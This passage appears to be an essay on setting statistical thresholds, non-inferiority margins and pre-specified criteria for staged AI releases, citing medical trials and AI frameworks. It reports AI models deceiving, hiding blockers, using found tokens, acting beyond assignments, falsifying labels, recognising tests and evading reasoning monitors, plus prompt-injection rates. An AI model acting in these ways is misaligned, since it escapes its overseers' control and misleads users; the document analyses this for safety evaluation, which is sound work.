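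Replacing a model during the follow-up period also makes the results harder to interpret. A clinician who starts with one model in January may be using its successor by May, and by December nobody can attribute a loss of skill to either. The developer could keep the first model running for the people in the study, but it would have to pay for the computing, and they would miss any improvements. Keeping the old model may also be less safe, because it can have weaker safeguards, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in comparison with Astra.

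Follow-up also needs a comparison group. The most reliable is a randomly chosen holdout group that does not get access while others do. The people in it forgo any benefit, which may be acceptable for a writing assistant but is much harder to defend for a tool that protects hospitals from attack. They may also find a substitute. Durkin and colleagues describe a randomised study of Boston's pre-K in which 72% of the control children attended another of the city's pre-K programmes and only about 3% had no preschool at all. The study therefore provided little evidence about the effect of attending preschool compared with not attending. A holdout group for one company's model will likewise contain many people who use a rival's.

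If the holdout group gets the next model after three months, the comparison ends before slow effects appear. The developer could instead withhold several successive models from a small group of volunteers. It would then learn the effect of long-term access to the whole series, which is what matters for something like clinical skill, but not which model caused it. The volunteers would also have to do without the models for perhaps a year or two, and many would drop out.

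How far an old result applies to a new model depends on what caused the result. The laboratory novices failed partly because the models gave them wrong answers, and that part of the finding may no longer hold once a model gives right ones. At Penda, clinicians fully followed the tool's advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 serious warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. A more capable model would not necessarily change how busy clinicians respond to warnings, so Penda should expect the same problem with the next model until it has measured otherwise.

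## Setting the threshold and the size of the rollout

After choosing an outcome and a way to measure it, a developer has to decide how good the result must be and how many cases it needs to trust that result. These decisions depend on each other, because a strict threshold achieves little if the limited release is too small to reveal a breach. However, a larger release exposes more people to the harm the developer is trying to rule out.

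### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level, such as one serious failure in 100,000 tasks. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is absolute, although it measures a model's ability rather than the harm it does. A model reaches it by attacking well-protected systems, regardless of how its predecessor performed. GPT-6 Astra reached this level, and GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI still has to apply strong safeguards to such models, but now that successive models reach the level, it no longer helps anyone decide which of them is fit for release.

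An absolute threshold also needs a unit, such as failures per attack or failures per attacker. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will obey them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, so it would pass a limit of 1% failures per attack. However, an attacker who can try 100 times would succeed at least once about 19% of the time if the attempts were independent, so Astra would fail a limit of 1% per attacker.

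A threshold relative to a predecessor is easier to set. Developers often build their safety tests from unusually difficult cases, so an 8% error rate on such a test doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. But if the previous model failed 40% of the same cases, the comparison still shows improvement on those cases. OpenAI based most of its safety case for GPT-6 Astra on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

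The baseline has to stay fixed, though. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that the scores had changed during the day. The hallucination rate started at 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, dropped to 2% and 9.4%, and later returned to the original figures. Astra therefore hallucinated about a third as often as Sol by the original figures and about a fifth as often by the lower ones, so it would have met a criterion of at most a quarter only while the lower figures were posted. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then looked into changing it back. To prevent this, the developer has to record which version of the old model it will use, on which tests and with which settings.

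The comparator can also be a rival's product, as in Google's argument that a release adds little risk if an equally capable model with few safeguards is already public. Under such a standard, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the most permissive product on the market helps with 10% of dangerous requests, and each company allows its next model to be one percentage point worse than the most permissive product at the time. After ten such releases, the figure is 20%.

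### Small losses that add up

Developers can rarely demand that a new model be no worse at all. A finite test cannot prove that two models are exactly equal. A model that is much better at medicine may also be worth a slightly higher rate of some minor fault. The non-inferiority margin sets how much worse is acceptable. It should depend on how serious the harm is and what people gain in return, not on how small a difference the available sample can detect.

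If each release is compared only with the previous model, the accepted losses compound. Suppose a developer allows each release to fail up to 10% more often than the last. The failure rate can then be 10% higher after one release, 21% higher after two, and 61% higher after five (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though every release passed. Medical statisticians call this "biocreep". It happens when each new drug is tested against a slightly worse predecessor, until an approved drug may be hardly better than a placebo.

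Something similar may be happening to the monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models, which already worked less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This limit is a non-inferiority margin, but OpenAI gave no number for it. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this model was even better at evading the monitors in some tests. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI is close to the limit or has already reached it.

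A second, fixed comparator would stop the drift. A developer could require each new model to be no more than 10% worse than its predecessor and no more than 15% worse than a named older model (both figures are invented). The developer would have to keep the old model and run it again on each new set of tests, because tests change or become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests when recent models had become too good for them, and it warns readers not to compare scores across system cards because the data and the graders change.

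A model can be worse than its predecessor even when its test score is unchanged. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being tested than it had found with GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that such tests become more misleading over time, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score has probably got worse. He may be too pessimistic, since some models that recognise a test would have behaved well anyway, but the value of a margin on a test score still depends on how reliable the test is.

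### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back a model that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaved as OpenAI intended, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. It was more prone to deception than earlier models, and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task. OpenAI said that the model had become more persistent, and that the company had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the decision as a delay, whereas Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model.

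Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and released it the same day to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported about the same results as for GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file (see "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Resistance to jailbreaks had also fallen, so OpenAI made both new models refuse more high-risk requests.

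OpenAI's published reasons contain no threshold that would block the first model and pass the second. A rule that a new model must do no worse than the last released model on any alignment test would have blocked both. A rule that it must be no worse at staying within its authority would probably have blocked only the first, and so might a limit on some average of all the tests. A future model that never exceeded its authority but lied about its finished work twice as often as the last released model would pass the authority rule and fail the rule that covers every test.

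Both decisions may still have been right. A model that oversteps its authority and then hides it is more dangerous than one that fails to mention a missing file. OpenAI also substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent. But a developer who builds a different product on GPT-6.2 Astra may not use those instructions, so a rule that accepts a regression because a remedy exists should specify where the remedy has to work.

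OpenAI also preserved its baseline by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had to be judged against GPT-6 Astra, the model people were already using. If OpenAI had released the more deceptive GPT-6.1 first, GPT-6.2 might have looked like an improvement in honesty.

### What an absence of failures can show

Suppose that a model fails on a proportion p of tasks and that the tasks are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

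(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to p = 3/n. With no failures in 300 tasks, the true failure rate could therefore still be 1 in 100. At any higher rate, 300 tasks would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra used 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had once given to Codex. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. No task received a 4, the grade for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The bound is then 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. If people gave Astra 10 million tasks a day (an invented volume), this result would be compatible with roughly 550 such actions a day.

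Astra received no level 4 flags in the run, but it received 34 at level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. In one case, Astra found a service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages. At the rate seen in the run, 10 million tasks would produce about 6,300 level 3 flags. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 flags at level 3 and none at level 4, so the simulation could show that Astra was better at level 3 but could not distinguish the two models at level 4.

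The bound also holds only if the monitor catches every failure. If it caught only half, the bound would double to about 1 in 9,000, and OpenAI had found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. The tested tasks must also resemble those in the wider release. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Both figures are consistent with the clean result on office programming, but a developer could not use that result to bound Astra's behaviour on hacking tasks.

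More test cases do not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the 3/n rule, the second result gives an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 6,700. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, including in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

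Where the assumptions hold, the rule also limits how large the next stage should be. After n tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many tasks, the developer has to be prepared for 3k failures, whatever n was. A tenfold expansion could bring 30 failures, and a hundredfold expansion could bring 300. If the developer could tolerate 30 failures but not 300, it should expand tenfold and reassess before expanding further.

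For some harms even three failures are too many, so no clean run is enough by itself to justify a larger stage, and the developer needs a second barrier. If fewer than 1 task in 18,000 leads to an attempted attack, and a separate control stops 99% of attempts, then at most about 1 task in 1.8 million leads to a completed attack. This calculation holds only if the control works equally well on the attempts that matter. A model that hides its reasoning when it misbehaves would defeat both barriers.

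### How many cases a comparison needs

A developer that compares two groups, such as users with the new model and users with the old one, has to consider statistical power, the chance that the comparison will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With failure rates of p₁ and p₂ and the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

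n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% power. When failures are rare and the developer wants to detect a doubling, the formula reduces to about 23.5 divided by the original rate. The table shows the results for a hypothetical limited release that handles 20,000 tasks a day, split evenly between the two models.

| Original failure rate | Cases per group to detect a doubling | Time needed |
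|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 2 to 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million | More than 6 years |

A limited release can therefore give good evidence within days about common faults, such as blocked requests or wrong answers, but it can't give statistical evidence about a one-in-a-million disaster. Google took thirteen days to open Gemini 4 Argon to everyone. In that time, a release of the size in the table could have detected a doubling in the rate of a fault only if the original rate was at least about 1 in 5,500.

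The people who have access must also use the model. Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery shows how much this matters. The state had money to add about 10,000 adults to Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Around 90,000 people joined the waiting list, and the state drew names by lottery. About two years later, Katherine Baicker, Sarah Taubman and colleagues examined 12,229 adults around Portland, including both lottery winners and losers. *The Oregon Experiment* (2013) reports the results.

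Many lottery winners never completed an application or turned out not to qualify, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only about 24 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the insurance itself, the researchers divided the difference between winners and losers by 0.24, which made the margin of error about four times as wide as it would have been with full take-up. Matching the precision of full take-up would have required about 17 times as many people.

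In the control group, 16.3% of people had high blood pressure. Medicaid lowered this by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 4.5, so the insurance might have removed more than two fifths of cases or added more than a quarter. The share with high blood sugar fell by 0.9 points from 5.1%, and that interval also included both a large benefit and some harm. The researchers would have needed roughly 30 times as many people to detect a fall of that size with 80% power. They found clearer effects on depression, where positive screens fell by about 9 points from 30%, and on crippling medical bills, which almost disappeared.

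The results appeared while states were deciding whether to expand Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, and both sides cited them in support. Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that states should not expand a programme that had failed to improve physical health. The health researchers Aaron Carroll and Austin Frakt replied that the study had been too small to detect the improvements that doctors would expect. On physical health, Carroll and Frakt had the stronger statistical argument, because a result compatible with a large benefit is not evidence of failure, though it is not evidence of success either. No legislature had said in advance how much improvement in blood pressure it required, or whether relief from depression and debt would be enough without one. With a threshold, researchers could have seen before the study began that the sample was too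 small to settle the question, although the threshold would not have narrowed the confidence intervals.

### Clustered cases and repeated looks

The calculations so far treat every task as independent, but tasks from one user resemble each other. A programmer who often gives vague instructions will meet the same fault many times. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of tasks per user and ρ measures how similar one user's tasks are, from 0 (no more alike than tasks from different users) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same information.

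If 1,000 users supply 54,000 tasks and ρ is 0.1 (both the number of users and ρ are invented), the design effect is 6.3, which leaves about 8,600 effective cases. A clean run would then rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,900, rather than the 1 in 18,000 it would if the tasks were independent. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult faced the same problem, because its 9,347 patients saw only 103 clinicians. Even a ρ of 0.02 would have reduced them to the equivalent of about 3,300 independent patients. In a limited release, the developer therefore usually learns more by recruiting more users than by collecting more tasks from the same ones. Misuse can be even more concentrated, since one person who finds a jailbreak can use it thousands of times or post it online for others.

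Developers can also mislead themselves by checking the results too often, for example every morning on a live dashboard. If two models do not differ, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Testing the accumulating data up to five times, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that rate to about 14%, and testing up to ten times raises it to about 19%.

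A developer that keeps retrying can also get a clean run by chance. If the true failure rate is 1 in 18,000, a model has a 5% chance of a clean run, meaning 54,000 tasks completed without a failure. If the developer makes a small change after each failed run and none of the changes makes any difference, it still has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. A criterion that requires a clean run should therefore limit the number of attempts or count the failures from all of them.

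Medical trials handle repeated looks at the data by dividing the permitted error among them. Under a method Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five looks can stop at the first only for a result so extreme that chance would produce it about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold is about 4%, close to the usual 5%. This suits a decision to expand, because an early lucky result will almost never be enough. For detecting harm, a developer may reasonably choose a more sensitive rule and accept some false alarms, since a pause usually does less damage than a week of serious incidents.

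### The Swedish breast-screening trial

A trial of AI in Swedish breast screening shows how an absolute threshold and a non-inferiority margin can work together. The software only reads mammograms, so the trial is useful here for its method. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either this double reading or a procedure that used AI. In the AI procedure, the software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

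The researchers had set a safety floor in advance, which required the AI group to have more than three detected cancers per 1,000 women in an early analysis of about 80,000 women. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that the AI group had 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, while the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The floor was low, since a system that found two fifths fewer cancers than ordinary screening would just about have met it. Meeting the floor could rule out a disastrous failure early on, but could not show that the AI was good enough to adopt.

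For that, the researchers used interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed. The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, and the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below that limit. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI passed. It also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms.

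The 20% margin was hard to meet, even though it would have tolerated about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women. Each group had so few interval cancers that the confidence interval was wide, and the AI group needed about 11% fewer of these cancers than the control group to keep the whole confidence interval below the limit. Software exactly as good as the second radiologist would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. A developer planning a limited release can do this calculation before it starts. If a model only as safe as the old one would probably fail, the developer can recruit more users or justify a wider margin before anyone knows the result.

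The pass applies only to the software the trial tested. If a hospital replaced it five times, and each version just met a 20% margin against the one before, interval cancers could reach two and a half times the original rate. To prevent this, each new version would need to be compared with double reading by radiologists, and a comparison on the scale of MASAI takes almost five years from first mammogram to final result.

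## Fixing criteria in advance and changing them later

The Swedish breast-screening researchers chose their 20% margin before they had any results. If they had chosen it after learning that the upper confidence limit was 18%, a result below the margin would have proved very little. Most people accept this reasoning for medical trials, but it is less obviously right for an AI release, because developers learn a lot during a release and want to use what they learn.

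### The argument for pre-specification

The case for fixing a criterion in advance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who run a rollout have a stake in its result.
2. They can usually read the result in several ways.
3. If they commit publicly to a criterion beforehand, fewer readings remain open to them.
4. What they gain from this is worth more than what they lose by ignoring later lessons.
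5. They should therefore fix the criterion before anyone knows the results.

The argument for fixing criteria in advance applies when a result is ambiguous and the people interpreting it have a stake in the outcome. Someone with no preference might misread an ambiguous result, but would be as likely to err in one direction as the other. If the result were clear enough, even a very motivated reader could not interpret it to suit their preference.

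### Stakes and readings

Like Campbell's trapped administrators, the officials behind several English health pilots had a stake in success. The Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013) summarises a seminar at which Stefanie Ettelt said these officials had assumed from the outset that their policies worked and expected the pilots to support a request to the Treasury for money. Other participants remembered a growing intolerance of bad news in some departments, which could put pressure on evaluators. These are recollections, some from researchers whose findings ministers had ignored, but they agree with what Ettelt and her colleagues found in documents and interviews.

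An AI developer also has an interest in safety, since a serious incident could drive away customers and bring regulation. That interest is unlikely to offset the incentive to launch, because launch revenue arrives quickly, while an incident may never happen or may be impossible to trace to the model.

One set of results can support opposite conclusions, as a study of a village development programme in Sierra Leone shows. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied 236 villages, half of which received grants and help with organising local projects. The programme's sponsors hoped that it would also make village decision-making more inclusive. The researchers had written down their hypotheses before analysing the data, and they found almost no effect on local institutions. *Reshaping Institutions* (2012) shows that, without a plan, they could have selected a few significant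 results from more than 300 outcomes and argued either that the programme had strengthened village institutions or that it had weakened them.

Analysts can disagree even when none of them has an obvious stake in the result. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees showed more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. Choosing a method in advance would have stopped a team from picking the one that gave the answer it wanted, but the answer would still have depended on the method. A developer should therefore also check whether a model that passes would have failed under an equally reasonable analysis.

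### The large heart trials

The best-known evidence that prior commitment changes results is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. In all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, the researchers had declared their primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, before publication.

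Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to call one of those measures the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Other things changed around 2000 besides registration. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo comparisons were about as common before and after, so tougher comparators do not explain the fall. But they could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin concluded that they could not say registration caused the fall.

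Judging by their list of trials, a change in what researchers measured explains little of the fall. Many early trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing a heart attack. But on a rough count of only the trials judged by deaths or illness, 7 of 14 early trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

A more serious difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register opened. Their researchers can't have registered before starting, so registration could restrict how they reported the results but hardly how they designed the trials. Deaths are also a useful check, because researchers cannot easily redefine them. Five of the 24 early trials that reported deaths from all causes found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. Selective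 choice of outcomes would not produce that difference, although chance could. Registration probably accounts for a good part of the drop from 57% to 8%, but there is no reason to think it accounts for the whole drop.

### Pre-analysis plans in economics

Economists have since tested a more detailed commitment, the pre-analysis plan, in which researchers record their hypotheses, measures and statistical methods before they see the data. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test results from economics experiments published between 2018 and 2021. Selective reporting produces an unusually large number of results that are only just statistically significant. Registration alone did not reduce this excess, often because the entries were too vague to constrain researchers. The excess was smaller where researchers had also written a full plan. Careful researchers may be more likely to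 write plans, however, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. George Ofosu and Daniel Posner (2023) compared plans in economics and political science with the papers that followed and found that only 61% of the papers reported results for every main hypothesis.

Both findings suggest that a public commitment narrows the possible readings only if it is detailed and someone later compares it with the report. OpenAI's promise to limit any further loss of monitoring includes no figure, so it resembles the vague entries in Brodeur's sample.

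### What a commitment costs

The economist Benjamin Olken set out the main practical objection to fixing analyses in advance in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015). Researchers normally choose their next analysis after seeing the last one. To fix everything in advance, they would have to decide what to do after every possible result, and most of that work would be wasted. If a developer tracks five outcomes in a limited release, and each can improve, worsen or stay the same, it would have to plan for 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

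A decision to expand needs far less planning than a research paper, though. A developer with one main benefit and three harm limits can write a single rule to expand only if the model meets all four criteria. The developer does not have to explain in advance why a model might fail one of them. Olken himself found plans particularly useful when a study's sponsor cares about the answer, because the researchers can point to the agreed plan if the sponsor dislikes the findings.

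Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and four co-authors, including Olken, later argued for short plans in their 2020 paper *In Praise of Moderation*. They worried that editors and readers would treat any departure from a plan as suspicious, and that researchers would stop following up surprising results. They proposed that researchers specify a few central hypotheses, publish a brief report of what the plan produced, and explore everything else freely in the paper. Developers could copy this almost unchanged, although they may want to act on a surprising result the same week, whereas in economics it usually leads to another paper.

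OpenAI objects that deployment reveals problems nobody foresaw. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company wrote that it had worried about political disinformation when it opened access to GPT-3, but then caught people using the model for many other purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A criterion based only on the credibility of fake news, which the Cornell survey measured for GPT-2, would have missed both.

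OpenAI was right that the list of harms had been too short, but it could have added new harms without dropping a limit on disinformation. Developers less often learn something that justifies removing a criterion. When they do, it is usually that a test no longer measures what they intended, as when OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had seen the material in ExploitBench during training. The fourth premise therefore exaggerates the drawbacks of commitment, because a developer that may amend its criteria under known rules does not have to ignore what it learns.

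Publicity also has a drawback. According to the Policy Innovation Research Unit, small, low-profile pilots may produce more learning than prominent ones, partly because politicians and the press leave them alone. A published criterion attracts attention and could make a sponsor more defensive about missing it. A developer could instead deposit a dated criterion with an outside body and publish it with the results. That would still reveal any later change, but nobody outside could object to a weak criterion before the release.

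### The Whole System Demonstrator

England's telehealth trial shows that a commitment by researchers achieves little if the people making the decision have not joined it. The Department of Health began the Whole System Demonstrator in 2008 in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. Its telehealth trial enrolled 3,230 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Researchers randomly assigned whole general practices to usual care or to telehealth, in which patients took readings such as weight, blood pressure or blood oxygen at home and sent them to health staff. The main outcome was the share of patients admitted to hospital within 12 months.

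In December 2011, before the researchers had published these results, the department released a short list of headline findings, including 45% lower mortality, 20% fewer emergency admissions and 8% lower hospital costs. The department called these early indications and said that they depended on using telehealth correctly. But that same month the prime minister, David Cameron, described the trial as a great success and announced a drive to reach three million people within five years. The department and the industry began the campaign, called 3millionlives, in January 2012.

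Adam Steventon and colleagues published the hospital results in the *BMJ* in June 2012. Within a year, 4.6% of the telehealth patients and 8.3% of the control patients had died, so the 45% reduction in deaths was correct. The difference in the main outcome, admission to hospital, was much smaller. Hospitals admitted 42.9% of telehealth patients and 48.2% of control patients that year, a relative reduction of 11%. The gap in emergency admissions was widest at the start of the trial, when admissions in the control group rose sharply. The researchers could not explain the rise but thought their recruitment method might have contributed to it. The saving in hospital costs was not statistically significant and did not include the cost of telehealth.

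In March 2013, Catherine Henderson and colleagues reported the economic results. They estimated that telehealth cost £92,000 for each additional quality-adjusted life year, a measure that counts one year in full health as one. The health service usually pays up to £20,000 or £30,000. They calculated an 11% chance that telehealth was cost-effective at the £30,000 limit. The cost per quality-adjusted life year fell to about £12,000 only if equipment became much cheaper and the service ran at full capacity. Their analysis covered 965 patients who had answered questionnaires, so it may have missed some of the value of fewer deaths.

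The 45% figure did not justify announcing a national campaign 15 months before the cost-effectiveness results. A defender of the department could fairly say that deaths matter more than admissions and that a minister would be foolish to ignore such a figure, but that is an argument about what the trial should have measured. If the department had written in 2008 that it would expand telehealth only if it cost less than £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, Cameron would have had to wait or openly override the rule. He could also have ordered a second trial with mortality as its main outcome. NHS England later replaced the campaign with a broader programme for care technology.

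### Thresholds for AI, and OpenAI's clause on rivals

In October 2023, shortly before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged AI companies to fix risk thresholds in advance. It advised defining them by "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold. The advice was voluntary. The government also accepted that predefined tests would probably miss some risks, and that companies might refine their thresholds periodically. It did not explain how an outsider could tell whether a company was refining a threshold or weakening it.

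In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. As Fortune reported, the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a medium risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

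Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that a race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone". OpenAI did state the exception before using it, which is better than inventing one under pressure. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it set no minimum for its own.

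The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI assesses before release. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and planned to address it through terms of service and monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced, and pointed out that the first version of the framework had defined a Critical level for models able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as their models approached them. But an anonymous safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI considered the change reasonable, because persuasion is vague and hard to test before release. OpenAI calls the framework "a living document" and expects to keep changing it.

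### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was closer to pre-specification than anything it has published since. The policy relied on evaluations chosen in advance, and Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. The table lists the main later changes, taken from Anthropic's changelog and from Williams and Freund's analysis of version 3.0, discussed below. "Looser" means that Anthropic has to do less or has more discretion.

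| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | No evaluations fixed in advance; an autonomy threshold prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | New threshold for AI research; new internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's evaluations early | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | None |
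| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; strongest security standards only recommended | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None (a threshold definition clarified) | None |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised, with no clear direction | None |
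| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports | Duty to disclose each redaction |

Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic explained for version 2.0 of its policy that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had already replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests they considered better, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first.

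The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It had previously excluded only the most capable insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was a jailbreak that many people could use, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This may be correct, but if so it had presumably been correct for some time, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet.

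Version 3.0 was the largest change. Anthropic said it made the change because a pause by one company would let less careful ones take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes the old policy did some good because it got staff across the company to work on resistance to jailbreaks, which he thinks they would not otherwise have achieved. But he saw no plausible way to reach the next level of security in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally burdensome. He felt this put "distortive pressure" on the assessment of risk, because staff knew what would follow if they declared that a model had crossed the threshold.

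A serious objection to strict commitments in general is that people who can't reinterpret a fixed threshold may be tempted to reinterpret the measurement instead. The temptation grows with the consequences of failing, so a criterion that could at worst delay one model by a month should distort judgement less than one that could stop a company's research for years.

Critics objected less to the new terms than to the broken expectation. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had made career decisions believing the promise would hold. Karnofsky had already written in the post that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding. He replied to the second critic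 that there was probably some truth in the complaint, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought it much better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he argued that breaking a promise damages trust even when there is a good reason for it.

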